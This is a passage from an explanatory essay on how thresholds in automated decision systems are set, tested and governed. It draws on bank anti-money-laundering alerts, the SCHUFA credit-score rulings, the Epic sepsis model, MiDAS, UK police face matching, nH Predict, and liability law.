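The middle band exists only because the underwriters are reasonably accurate. If they turned down only a fifth of future defaulters, referral would never be the best choice. Similarly, referring X-rays to radiologists did not improve the results of the two strongest tuberculosis products in Dhaka. The calculation also counts only the bank's money. A family that can't replace a broken-down car because the bank wrongly refused a loan may lose far more than the $500 the bank loses.

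The threshold for declining is hard to test, because the bank never learns whether the applicants it declined would have repaid. It could find out by lending to a random sample of them. If 15% defaulted, 200 such loans would cost about $65,000, so a bank might reasonably make fewer.

### Testing above and below the line

American banks must report suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury. Software raises an alert when a customer's activity exceeds a threshold, such as a set monthly total of cash deposits. An investigator then decides whether to file a report. Investigators normally don't see activity below the threshold.

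A bank tests a threshold by comparing cases just above it with cases just below it. Protiviti's *Tuning Suspicious Transaction Monitoring Scenarios* describes how a bank can change the threshold in a test system, generate the extra alerts and have staff investigate them as a trial. Deloitte's *Optimizing rule-based transaction monitoring systems* puts testing below the threshold first, because it can reveal suspicious activity that the bank is missing.

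In this invented example, the bank's line is $20,000 in cash deposits a month. Investigators examine 200 customers from each band.

| Monthly cash deposits | Customers | Worth reporting, of 200 sampled | Estimated reports in the band | Investigations per report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 to $25,000 (just above) | 400 | 24 | 48 | 8 |
| $15,000 to $20,000 (just below) | 900 | 12 | 54 | 17 |
| $10,000 to $15,000 | 2,500 | 2 | 25 | 100 |

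Lowering the threshold to $15,000 would add 900 investigations and about 54 reports a month. The sample is small, so the true number of added reports could be from about 28 to 92. Lowering the threshold again to $10,000 would add another 2,500 investigations and about 25 reports. A bank that considers 17 investigations per report worthwhile, but not 100, would set the threshold at $15,000. If the band just above the existing threshold had produced almost no reports, the bank would have had reason to raise it instead.

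The test covers only cases near the threshold, so it would miss a criminal who splits the money into small deposits across many accounts. It also relies on investigators' opinions, because banks seldom learn whether a customer they reported was laundering money. Investigators who know that a case fell below the threshold may dismiss it more readily, so it would be sensible to mix the samples and hide where each case came from.

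### How U.S. Bank used its tests

U.S. Bank ran these tests and then ignored the results. According to FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018), the bank capped alerts at the number its investigators could handle. In 2012, it had 30 investigators and more than $340 billion in assets.

Staff had been testing cases just below the limits since 2007. In November 2011, they concluded that, on average, half of the transactions they had tested over the past year had led to a report. That is about two investigations per report, which makes a far stronger case for lowering the limits than the invented example does. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York says in *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp* that the share of tested transactions leading to a report was regularly above 25% and as high as 80%.

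Some employees asked for lower thresholds, but the bank instead stopped the tests in April 2012. When it later reviewed some of the activity its limits had hidden, it filed 1,528 late reports covering more than $318 million. In 2018, its parent company agreed to a $528 million penalty over this and other failures. FinCEN also penalised a bank official personally, saying that subordinates and regulators had warned him about capping alerts.

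The towns in Akita also set their threshold by staff numbers, and the researchers there treated this as ordinary planning, but American regulators are stricter with banks. Before the U.S. Bank case, FinCEN had told the industry that it considered it reckless to cap alerts to suit staff numbers. This seems fair, since a bank has a legal duty to report suspicious activity and U.S. Bank could clearly have afforded more investigators.

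### Who has to approve the number

For 15 years, the main American guidance on banks' models was SR 11-7, a 2011 Federal Reserve letter developed jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. In April 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve, 2026).

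The new guidance is looser and lets each bank decide which practices suit its risks. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The agencies also withdrew a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) adds that the OCC has withdrawn its 1997 guidance on credit scoring.

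The guidance excludes simple rule-based software that has no statistical or financial theory behind it. A rule that raises an alert at $20,000 might fall outside it, even though changing that amount can matter as much as changing the cut-off on a statistical score. The guidance also excludes generative AI, for which the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a separate framework in November. Under that framework, systems that could do more harm may need closer human oversight and more independent validation, so a simple program that can move money may need tighter control than an advanced one that only drafts documents.

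In Britain, the Bank of England's supervisory statement SS1/23 has applied since May 2024 to banks allowed to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. The board approves the overall approach to model risk, and a named senior manager is responsible for it. Banks should also consider similar controls for important rule-based calculations that aren't strictly models, so a simple alert rule is less likely to be overlooked than under the American guidance.

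New York goes further for the banks it regulates. Part 504 of the New York Codes, Rules and Regulations requires them to document their thresholds and the assumptions behind them, test their monitoring programmes before and after launch, and keep checking that the thresholds are still relevant. They must also have policies for controlling, reporting and auditing changes.

The board or a senior officer must certify by 15 April each year that the bank complies, and the bank must keep the supporting records for five years, according to *Annual Board Resolution or Senior Officer(s) Compliance Finding*, another section of the same rules. Signatories confirm that they have taken all necessary steps to check compliance, according to Standard Chartered's *New York State DFS Rule 504* (2017). They don't have to approve each threshold individually.

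WilmerHale's *NYDFS Issues Final Rule Requiring Certification of Compliance with AML Transaction Monitoring* (2016) reports that New York's first draft would have stopped banks from adjusting their systems in response to large numbers of false alarms. The final rule allows more flexibility, which makes sense because a threshold that produces almost nothing but false alarms should be changed. It is hard to tell whether a bank raised a threshold for this reason or to save money, and a below-the-line test provides the most direct evidence.

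Some regulators name the people who can approve a change. Guidance from the Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates (CBUAE) gives the job to the compliance officer, the money-laundering reporting officer or senior management.

| Rules | Binding? | Who approves or answers for the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| US guidance of 2026 | No | The bank decides |
| Bank of England, SS1/23 | No, but supervisors expect banks to follow it | The board approves the framework, and a senior manager is responsible for it |
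| New York, Part 504 | Yes | The bank's own policies govern changes, and the board or a senior officer certifies compliance every year |
| UAE central bank guidance | Supervisory guidance | The compliance officer, reporting officer or senior management approves changes |

### Independent validation

SR 11-7 asked for *independent validation*, meaning that the people who test a model have no responsibility for developing or using it and no stake in whether it is approved. The 2026 guidance keeps the related idea of "effective challenge", which calls for critics with the expertise to find faults, the independence to report them and the standing to get the model changed. It puts less weight on which department the validators belong to and more on how rigorous their review is.

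A validator examines the model's design, compares its predictions with actual outcomes, and checks that someone is monitoring it. The seller of a model may keep its code and data secret, but the bank that buys it should still test how well it works and justify any adjustments the bank has made. For an alert threshold, the validator could draw a new sample of cases from above and below the threshold and see whether other investigators reach the same conclusions. For the refer band in lending, the validator could check whether the applicants whom underwriters approved later repaid their loans.

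Critics often say that validation becomes paperwork, and U.S. Bank is an extreme example. The manager of its monitoring software wrote the validation himself and asked a colleague to sign it, assuring the colleague that he was "not making any representation that [he was] validating anything". The OCC had already told the bank in 2010 that its validator wasn't independent. The manager wrote that an outside review would cost at least "tens of thousands", which is very little for a bank of that size.

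The 2026 guidance may reduce pointless paperwork, since banks can spend less time on models that matter little. It also gives banks more freedom to skip tests that might produce unwelcome results. More documentation wouldn't have solved U.S. Bank's problem, because its below-the-line tests had already revealed the fault. The employees who saw the results lacked the authority to change the threshold, and the chief compliance officer removed references to the alert caps from a presentation for the chief executive.

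### When the score is the decision

Many lenders buy scores from a credit agency. SCHUFA, the largest in Germany, gave a lender negative information about a woman, and the lender then refused her a loan. When she asked how SCHUFA had assessed her, it told her the score and outlined its method, but would not disclose the factors or their weights. It said that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

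The EU's Court of Justice rejected this defence in *Case C‑634/21* (2023). EU data protection law gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that significantly affect them and are based solely on automated processing. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused loans to applicants with poor scores. The Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

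Otherwise, the court reasoned, nobody would have to explain the score. SCHUFA could say it hadn't made a decision, and the bank usually wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

Such a decision is allowed only if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. The person must also be able to have a human intervene, give their view and contest the decision.

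A seller can't protect itself just by writing in its contracts that only the client decides, because what matters is how clients use the score. If a bank automatically declines everyone below 90, the score determines the outcome for those applicants, even though the bank chose the threshold. The seller has a better argument that the client decides if the bank sends those applicants to an underwriter who often approves them. To know which situation applies, a seller would need to ask its clients how often they depart from its scores.

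Not every credit score is a decision under the judgment. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* points out that national courts must determine case by case how much the score mattered. This is hard for applicants to prove because they rarely know how the bank reached its decision.

Later cases have dealt mostly with what an agency must explain. In C-203/22, decided in 2025, the Court of Justice held that a person is entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Providing a complicated formula isn't enough, and a company that claims trade secrecy must let the authority or court weigh that claim against the person's rights. The Wiesbaden court that referred the SCHUFA case later found that SCHUFA failed to explain the factors behind a consumer's score of 85.96%, according to PPC Land's *German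 court says Schufa must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*. Lenders also have duties, and PwC Legal advises them to tell customers how scores influence their decisions.

On 21 October 2026, Germany's Federal Court of Justice overturned the rulings in four cases about what SCHUFA must disclose. ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026) reports that a court in Dresden must hear the cases again. Nicolas (2026) explains in *SCHUFA-Urteil* that the main question is whether the company that received the score based its decision largely on it. According to Hesse (2026) in *SCHUFA vor Gericht*, SCHUFA doesn't have to disclose anything more for now, but the court strengthened consumers' position on proof. SCHUFA is already replacing its old scoring model, but Hubrig (2026) warns in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* against dismissing the rulings as outdated for that reason.

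The reasoning could apply beyond credit. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* notes that the 2023 judgment extended the law to companies that supply a score for others to use. A medical software company that says "only the doctor decides" might face the same argument if doctors almost always followed the software's score. The argument would be weaker if the company only processed data on the hospital's behalf, or if doctors examined every case themselves, as radiologists did in MASAI.

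### What hospitals and law firms would need

Lawyers do something similar to the below-the-line test when they sample the documents they have discarded. They usually sample from the whole pile to find out how much the review missed, whereas banks sample just below the threshold to find out whether moving it would be worthwhile. A hospital whose software clears scans could do both, but it would find far fewer cases. In the table of 1,000 invented mammograms, the cleared group closest to the threshold had three cancers among 300 women, so a sample of 200 would include only about two. Hospitals would have to pool their samples, and rereading would still miss cancers that weren't visible on the scan.

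An independent validator would also have to come from outside both the software's maker and the radiology department. Google employees helped set the thresholds in the London trial, and Vara employees co-authored the PRAIM study. A radiology department that wants to read fewer scans also has a stake in the result. The validator would need the scores of cleared cases, money for extra readings and the authority to suspend the software. If the maker has locked the threshold, the hospital would also need a contract that requires the maker to respond to the findings. Small hospitals could share a validator.

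The blind test in the chicken producers' litigation came close to effective challenge because a special master could require the review to continue. A law firm that relies on AI for its own work has no opponent or special master checking its error rate. If it plants errors to test its reviewers, lawyers from another team should run the test, and they shouldn't earn more when the AI service passes.

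## What has gone wrong in deployed systems?

Changing the threshold would not always have helped when a deployed system failed, though the threshold is often blamed. At Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, a sepsis alert missed two thirds of the patients who developed sepsis, and a different threshold would not have made it a good alert.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to an infection, and early treatment can save lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, which makes health-record software, released a model that repeatedly scores each hospital patient's risk of developing sepsis. Hundreds of American hospitals installed the model. Epic suggested a range for the alert threshold and let each hospital choose the exact number.

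Michigan Medicine set its threshold at 6, within Epic's range. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of these stays, and the model flagged 843 of them (33%) and missed the rest. It flagged 6,971 stays in total (18%), so about seven in eight flags were false. Of the patients with sepsis, the model flagged only 183 who had not received antibiotics promptly.

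Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study. The company argued that hospitals need to tune the threshold for whoever receives the alerts, and that 6 was a low setting, suited to a team that wants to check many patients. But at that setting the model already missed 67% of the cases and flagged 18% of the stays. A higher threshold would have missed more cases and a lower one would have flagged more stays, so the choice of threshold explains little of the failure.

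The larger problem was how the model ranked patients. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports that the model's AUC at Michigan was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own documents. Epic had also identified sepsis from billing codes, while the Michigan team had used clinical criteria. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the Michigan researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that billing codes alone are too imprecise to be useful to hospitals or patients.

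In 2022, Epic released a revised model that hospitals can retrain on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, all of which had retrained it. They calculated the threshold score each system would need to flag 60% of sepsis cases.

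| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Georgia) | MetroHealth (Ohio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that flags 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out because they had no usable score | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new model ranked patients better than the old one at every site, but the right threshold still varied widely between sites, even after local retraining. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have found fewer than 60% of its cases, and probably far fewer.

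The last row of the table matters because Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis patients met the criteria within that hour. With those patients included, a threshold of 14 would have flagged only about 42% of all sepsis cases in advance.

The alert load also remains heavy. Staff who responded to every score above the threshold would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each patient who developed sepsis within 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduces their number, but most flagged patients still don't have sepsis. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports similar results at a threshold of 25. Counted once per hospital stay, 14.5% of flags were correct and the AUC was 0.86. Counted by individual score, there were about 24 false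 alerts for every true one and the AUC was 0.62. A hospital that saw only the per-stay figures would badly underestimate how often alerts would interrupt its nurses.

By August 2025, 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals between them, were using the revised model. More than 100 organisations were still using the original.

### Google's eye screening in Thailand

Google's software for detecting diabetic eye disease was accurate on good photographs, but many clinics in Thailand couldn't take photographs that met its standard for image quality. Google had set that standard high to avoid wrong diagnoses. If a photograph didn't meet it, the software gave no result, and the nurse had to refer the patient to an eye specialist under the study's rules.

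Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics in two provinces. In the first six months, the software rejected 21% of 1,838 images. Bright rooms produce poor photographs of the retina, and only two of the clinics had a dedicated screening room that staff could darken. Nurses were annoyed when the software rejected images they thought they could read themselves. A referral could mean a long trip to a hospital and a day without pay, so some nurses discouraged patients from taking part.

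An earlier test could not have predicted the problem because all 25,326 of its images, which came from the Thai national programme, were good enough to grade. The test measured accuracy on images the software could accept, but not how many images it would reject. The IDx-DR trial, by contrast, reported the share of patients left without a diagnosis (4%).

The quality threshold explains most of the needless referrals, though darkened rooms and better cameras would also have reduced them. Lowering the threshold would have let through blurred images and caused more wrong diagnoses. The researchers instead changed the procedure so that an eye specialist would review the rejected photograph and the patient's records before anyone asked the patient to travel. This kept the threshold the same and made each deferral much less burdensome for the patient.

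The later results were good. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* covers 7,651 patients screened between December 2018 and March 2020. The software was 94.7% accurate for disease that threatened sight, and its specificity nearly matched that of the specialists who checked every image. The programme referred 2,412 patients (31.5%), but that total combines referrals for eye disease, poor vision and unusable images, so it doesn't show how many resulted from the image-quality threshold. A commentary on the study, *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*, describes the software's effect on the delivery of care as more interesting than its accuracy, and says the study left important questions about that effect unanswered.

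### Michigan's fraud detector

The Thai clinics had to refer too many people. Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency had the opposite problem, because it let a computer system decide on its own whether people had obtained benefits by fraud. The system, MiDAS, cost $52 million and went into use in October 2013. The agency was under financial pressure at the time. Unemployment had peaked at 15.3% after the 2008 crisis, and in 2010 the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion (University of Michigan, 2024).

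According to people who later sued, MiDAS looked for discrepancies between their records and their employers', then sent them a questionnaire. If they didn't answer within ten days, it could record fraud automatically. The threshold was therefore any discrepancy left unexplained by the deadline, and no employee decided the case first. Penalties could reach four times the amount in dispute.

Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the system flagged 53,633 cases of fraud in less than two years. When the state reviewed some of them, it found that 93% were wrong. Figures the agency released in 2017, after a fuller review, separate the findings the computer made alone from those in which an employee took part.

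| | Findings reviewed | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

The error rate was much lower when employees were involved, though they may have handled different kinds of cases, and 44% is still a terrible rate for accusations of fraud. Restoring human review would not have been enough, because the rules flagged the wrong people and many of the accused didn't know they had to respond. The state auditor found that the agency had failed to give people proper notice in 2014, which kept them from appealing in time, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017).

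Under Chow's rule, this was a poor choice for automation. If a review by an employee cost $50 and a false accusation cost the claimant $5,000, the computer should have decided alone only when its chance of being wrong was below 1%. A false accusation could actually cost much more. Bridge Michigan describes a Ford worker, Jason Doss, who lost a quarter of his pay for almost two years, a total of more than $14,000.

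The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015, and a 2017 federal settlement made that change binding, according to the agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). In a separate case, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that claimants could seek damages from the state for violating their right to due process. The state then agreed to pay $20 million. It also acknowledged that nobody had double-checked the computer's conclusions, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants falsely accused*.

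Most of the accused got nothing from that settlement, which covered only people who had lost money on or after 9 March 2015. A news report in the AI Incident Database puts that group at about 8,100 of the roughly 40,000 people accused by computer. The average payment would be about $2,500 before lawyers' fees.

### The British police's face-matching threshold

In Michigan, nobody had measured the system's errors before it went live. British police chiefs raised a threshold because of error measurements, then lowered it again a month later.

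Police in the UK can compare a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from a security camera, with about 19 million photographs in the Police National Database. The software, made by the German company Cognitec, gives each pair of faces a similarity score and lists the photographs that score above a threshold. A trained operator and then an investigator look at the results.

The Home Office, the ministry that provides the system, commissioned a test of it. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) gives the results at several thresholds. The false match rate in the table is the share of searches that returned a match even though the person in the picture wasn't in the database.

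| Threshold | Right person found | False match rate, everyone | Black women | White women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 14.9% |

At a threshold of 0.80, a search for a Black woman was almost 100 times as likely to produce a false match as a search for a white woman. At 0.90, there were no false matches, but the system found the right person in 98% of searches for Asian people, 91% for white people and 87% for Black people. The stricter setting would miss more suspects, which is a less serious harm to an individual than a false accusation, though victims of crime might disagree.

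The rates in real searches could well be worse. The laboratory used clear photographs and searched about 180,000 images. A database 100 times as large offers many more chances for a false match.

*UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey, December 2025) reported that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates the forces, then ordered a higher threshold that greatly reduced the bias. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the order the following month. According to its documents, the higher threshold had cut the share of searches with a potential match from 56% to 14%. At 25,000 searches a month, that is a fall from about 14,000 to 3,500.

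Some of the leads the forces complained of losing were surely correct. In the laboratory, however, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 reduced the share of correct matches found by only seven percentage points. Either most of the leads lost in practice were false, or security-camera pictures score so much lower than the laboratory's photographs that the higher threshold also discarded many true matches. Police could have checked which by rerunning a few hundred solved cases at both thresholds, but no published figures suggest that they did.

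The threshold accounts for nearly all of the change in false matches but less of the bias, which comes from the software. The police were using a 2020 version, which Cognitec had since updated several times, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. Newer software might have reduced false matches without losing so many leads.

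The Home Office and the NPCC refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test says only that the operational setting finds the right person in over 99% of searches. In the laboratory's results, that rate corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower.

In the same document, the Home Office emphasises that people check every potential match and look for other evidence before acting. It had also bought a new algorithm that independent testers found could run without significant bias, and asked the police inspectorate to examine how forces use the technology. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, says in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had learned of the bias only a week earlier, despite regular contact with the Home Office.

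The inspectors' findings, reported in November 2026, weaken the Home Office's main defence. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) reports that some investigators didn't know a match was only a lead, and that in a small number of cases officers relied too heavily on matches and took inappropriate action. Lawyers who filed invented citations made a similar mistake. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026) gives the inspectors' figure of 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, of which 74% returned at least one possible match.

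Nobody knows how many innocent people the police have questioned as a result. Forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, but the inspectors found gaps in the records, so the lack of reports is weak evidence that none happened. In November 2026, the government announced new laws and an independent watchdog for police use of the technology (Home Office, *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*, 2026).

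### The nH Predict lawsuit

A person who reviews a case may also have little freedom to disagree with the software. This is the central allegation in a lawsuit against UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, over nH Predict, a program from its subsidiary naviHealth. The program compares a patient with past patients to estimate how many days of care the patient will need in a nursing home or at home after leaving hospital. The lawsuit concerns Medicare Advantage, the private insurance plans that the US government funds mainly for people over 65.

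In November 2023, the families of two deceased policyholders sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota. They allege that the company used predictions of how long nursing-home stays would last to stop paying for care that doctors considered necessary. They say it told employees to keep stays within 1% of the prediction and disciplined those who didn't. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If this is true, employees had practically no room to use their own judgment, even if their job descriptions allowed it.

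UnitedHealth denies this. It says the program doesn't make coverage decisions and only helps inform care providers and families about what the patient may need. The company says that coverage decisions follow the government's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan, and that the lawsuit has no merit.

In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed several of the families' claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He allowed two to continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. The families had argued that the plan documents promised decisions by clinical staff. The judge had to assume at that stage that the allegations were true, so he did not decide whether they are.

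The lawsuit's best-known figure is an error rate of 90%. This is the families' estimate of the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and they also say that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. Of 10,000 denials, that would mean 20 appeals and 18 reversals. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so we can't tell from these reversals whether the other 9,980 denials were mostly right or mostly wrong.

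In October 2024, a US Senate subcommittee found that UnitedHealth's rate of refusing requests for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. That is consistent with the families' account, but it doesn't establish that nH Predict caused the rise or that the additional refusals were wrong.

### What a local check would have caught

The five cases have different causes, and only some of them would have shown up in a test on local data.

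| Case | Main cause | Would a local check have caught it? |
|---|---|---|
| Epic's original model at Michigan | Poor ranking of patients | Yes, from past cases |
| Google's software in Thailand | An image standard that clinics couldn't meet, and costly referrals | Yes, from the rejection rate |
| MiDAS | Bad rules, poor notice and no human review | Yes, from a small sample |
| British police searches | Biased software, and a preference for more leads | A test found the bias, and police chiefs reversed the remedy |
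| nH Predict (alleged) | Pressure on employees to follow the prediction | Only if somebody counted how often they departed from it |

The first three checks would have taken little work. At Michigan Medicine, about 100 patients developed sepsis in any two weeks. A sample of that size would have placed the alert's sensitivity between 24% and 43%, precise enough to reject the alert. With MiDAS, an employee who investigated ten of the computer's findings would almost certainly have found at least five wrong. In Thailand, a few days of photographs from each clinic would have revealed the rejections, much as a count of call-backs exposed the mammography thresholds in Grampian and London.

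Testing accuracy wouldn't have been enough in the other two cases. The British police needed someone with the authority to keep the stricter threshold, or at least to demand evidence that recovering the lost leads justified the additional false matches. U.S. Bank also had its own test results, and it stopped testing. For a program like nH Predict, the useful measurement is how often employees depart from the prediction and what happens to them when they do. An insurer could collect this data from its own records in a month, but it would have little reason to publish it.

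## Who is liable for a threshold, and who should choose it?

Suppose the chest X-ray software clears a patient whose score is 9, below the threshold of 10, so no radiologist looks at the X-ray. A year later the patient learns they have lung cancer, and a specialist can see it in hindsight on the first X-ray. The patient could sue the maker, the hospital or a clinician. The chances of winning depend on the country and on who set the threshold.

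Few courts have decided similar cases. Mello and Guha (2024), in *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, reviewed 803 court cases and studied 51 decisions about physical injuries involving AI or other software, some of them outside medicine. They found that courts seldom distinguish AI from older software. *Medical damage liability risk of medical AI*, which examines the use of DeepSeek's models in Chinese hospitals, reports no lawsuits there.

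### The claims in the United States

A patient suing the maker would argue that the software was defective. American courts have been reluctant to apply product liability law to software because it isn't a tangible object. Most states also require the patient to show that a reasonable, safer design existed and that the injury was foreseeable. According to Mello and Guha, plaintiffs often lose because they can show that the software made an error but can't identify the design fault behind it.

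A threshold should make that easier, because the patient can name the safer design. With a threshold of 8, a radiologist would have seen the X-ray. The maker could reply that some patients will be missed at any threshold, and that a threshold of 8 would have sent radiologists many more X-rays of healthy patients. The patient would then have to show that 8 was better for patients overall, which requires the maker's results at both settings.

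Federal law blocks some state claims over devices that the FDA has reviewed. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court applied this rule to devices that had gone through the agency's strictest review. Most AI devices go through a less strict review, so their makers will often find this defence harder to use.

The closest decided case is *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation* (2023). A heart-screening program classed a young adult with a family history of heart defects as "normal", the physicians accepted the result, and the patient died weeks later. The court allowed a trial on the claim that the physicians should have questioned the result or reached the right answer themselves. It dismissed the ordinary negligence claim against the developer, partly because the licence left the final decision to the physicians. HLC's *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability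 frameworks* suggests that developers could also reduce their risk by stating in marketing and training that a tool only supplements medical judgment.

Such a clause makes little sense for software that clears X-rays on its own, since hospitals buy it so that radiologists don't have to read those X-rays. A court might enforce the clause anyway, so a hospital should look for it before signing.

The radiologist never saw the X-ray, so would be hard to sue. The doctor who ordered it might be easier to sue if the patient had been coughing blood and the doctor accepted a normal result without ordering more tests. The patient would have to show that relying on the software was unreasonable.

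The remaining party that could be liable is the hospital. In *Ambrose v. St. Joseph's Hospital of Atlanta*, the plaintiffs alleged that the hospital had failed to update the software on a surgical microscope. In another case, someone made an error while reprogramming an infusion pump, and the patient received a lethal dose of morphine. The lawsuit named the physicians, a technician and the clinic.

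A hospital that changes a threshold is also reprogramming a device. Suppose it had raised the threshold to 15, and the patient's X-ray scored 14. At the maker's setting, a radiologist would have read it. The hospital's own test on 1,000 past X-rays had predicted four more missed abnormalities at 15, so the patient could use the test to prove that the harm was foreseeable. The hospital would have little defence without a test, but it could use this one to show that it had weighed those misses against shorter waits for other patients.

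A hospital that ignored a warning would probably be in the worst position. If the maker had warned that scores from a new X-ray machine ran low and advised a threshold of 7, and the hospital had left it at 10, the patient could show that the hospital knew about the danger and could easily have removed it.

Contracts can settle in advance who pays. Mello and Guha think hospitals have the bargaining power to demand good terms because many developers compete for their business. They suggest, for example, that the developer pay for errors in the model's output and the hospital for poor deployment or misuse. A missed cancer that scores just below the threshold could count as either kind of error, since the model scored it too low or somebody set the threshold too high. The contract should therefore state the threshold, who chose it, and who pays if one side changes it or ignores the other's warning.

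### The EU's new product liability rules

The claim against the maker will be easier under the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024). It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament. Older products stay under the 1985 rules.

Under the new Directive, software is a product even if it runs in the cloud, and the company that provides an AI system counts as its manufacturer. The patient has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused an injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety the public is entitled to expect. If its whole purpose is to prevent harm, as with a smoke alarm, the court must take into account any failure to prevent that harm.

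Cancer-detection software arguably has that purpose. But if the maker had said that the software would clear 1% of abnormal X-rays, and it did, a court might decide that this patient was unlucky and the product was not defective. Under the Directive, a judge may have to decide how many misses the public should expect, which is the same value judgment that went into setting the threshold.

The patient would at least have better access to evidence. Once the claim is plausible, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, which could include the software's performance at other thresholds. If the maker refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. If the technology still makes proof excessively difficult, the patient only has to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The maker can rebut these presumptions. A patient who sues could therefore see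 figures that the hospital had no general right to see when it bought the software.

A licence like the one in *Sampson* would not protect the maker against a claim by the patient, and a warning can't make a defective product safe. A mistake by the hospital also doesn't reduce what the maker of a defective product owes the patient. The table shows how responsibility would probably shift in the EU.

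| What happened | Maker | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| The maker locked the threshold at 10 | Liable if the software missed more than the public should expect | Liable only if at fault under national law |
| The hospital chose 15 from settings the maker offered | Still liable for a defect, since it offered 15 | Liable only if at fault |
| The hospital changed a locked threshold without the maker's consent | Can argue that the hospital created the defect | May count as the manufacturer |
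| The hospital did not install a correction | Liable if the threshold was unsafe from the start | Probably at fault |

The third row applies when the hospital's change is a "substantial modification", much as under Article 25 of the AI Act. If product safety law doesn't settle the question, a change is substantial when it increases the risk and alters the product's performance in a way the maker's risk assessment didn't foresee. Moving the threshold from 10 to 15 raised the number of missed abnormalities in the hospital's test from two to six, so the change would probably qualify unless the maker had assessed that setting. The maker remains responsible if it agreed to the change.

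National law still governs claims that a hospital or doctor was at fault. In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault claims involving AI easier to prove, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. The AI Act doesn't give injured patients a right to compensation. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026, while the centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act was enough.

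The Directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to property and data. Someone who loses money because a bank's software wrongly refused a loan will usually have no claim, and neither will a woman whose only harm is two weeks of anxiety while she waits for the result of a needless biopsy. In medicine, liability therefore gives makers and hospitals much more reason to avoid missing disease than to avoid false alarms.

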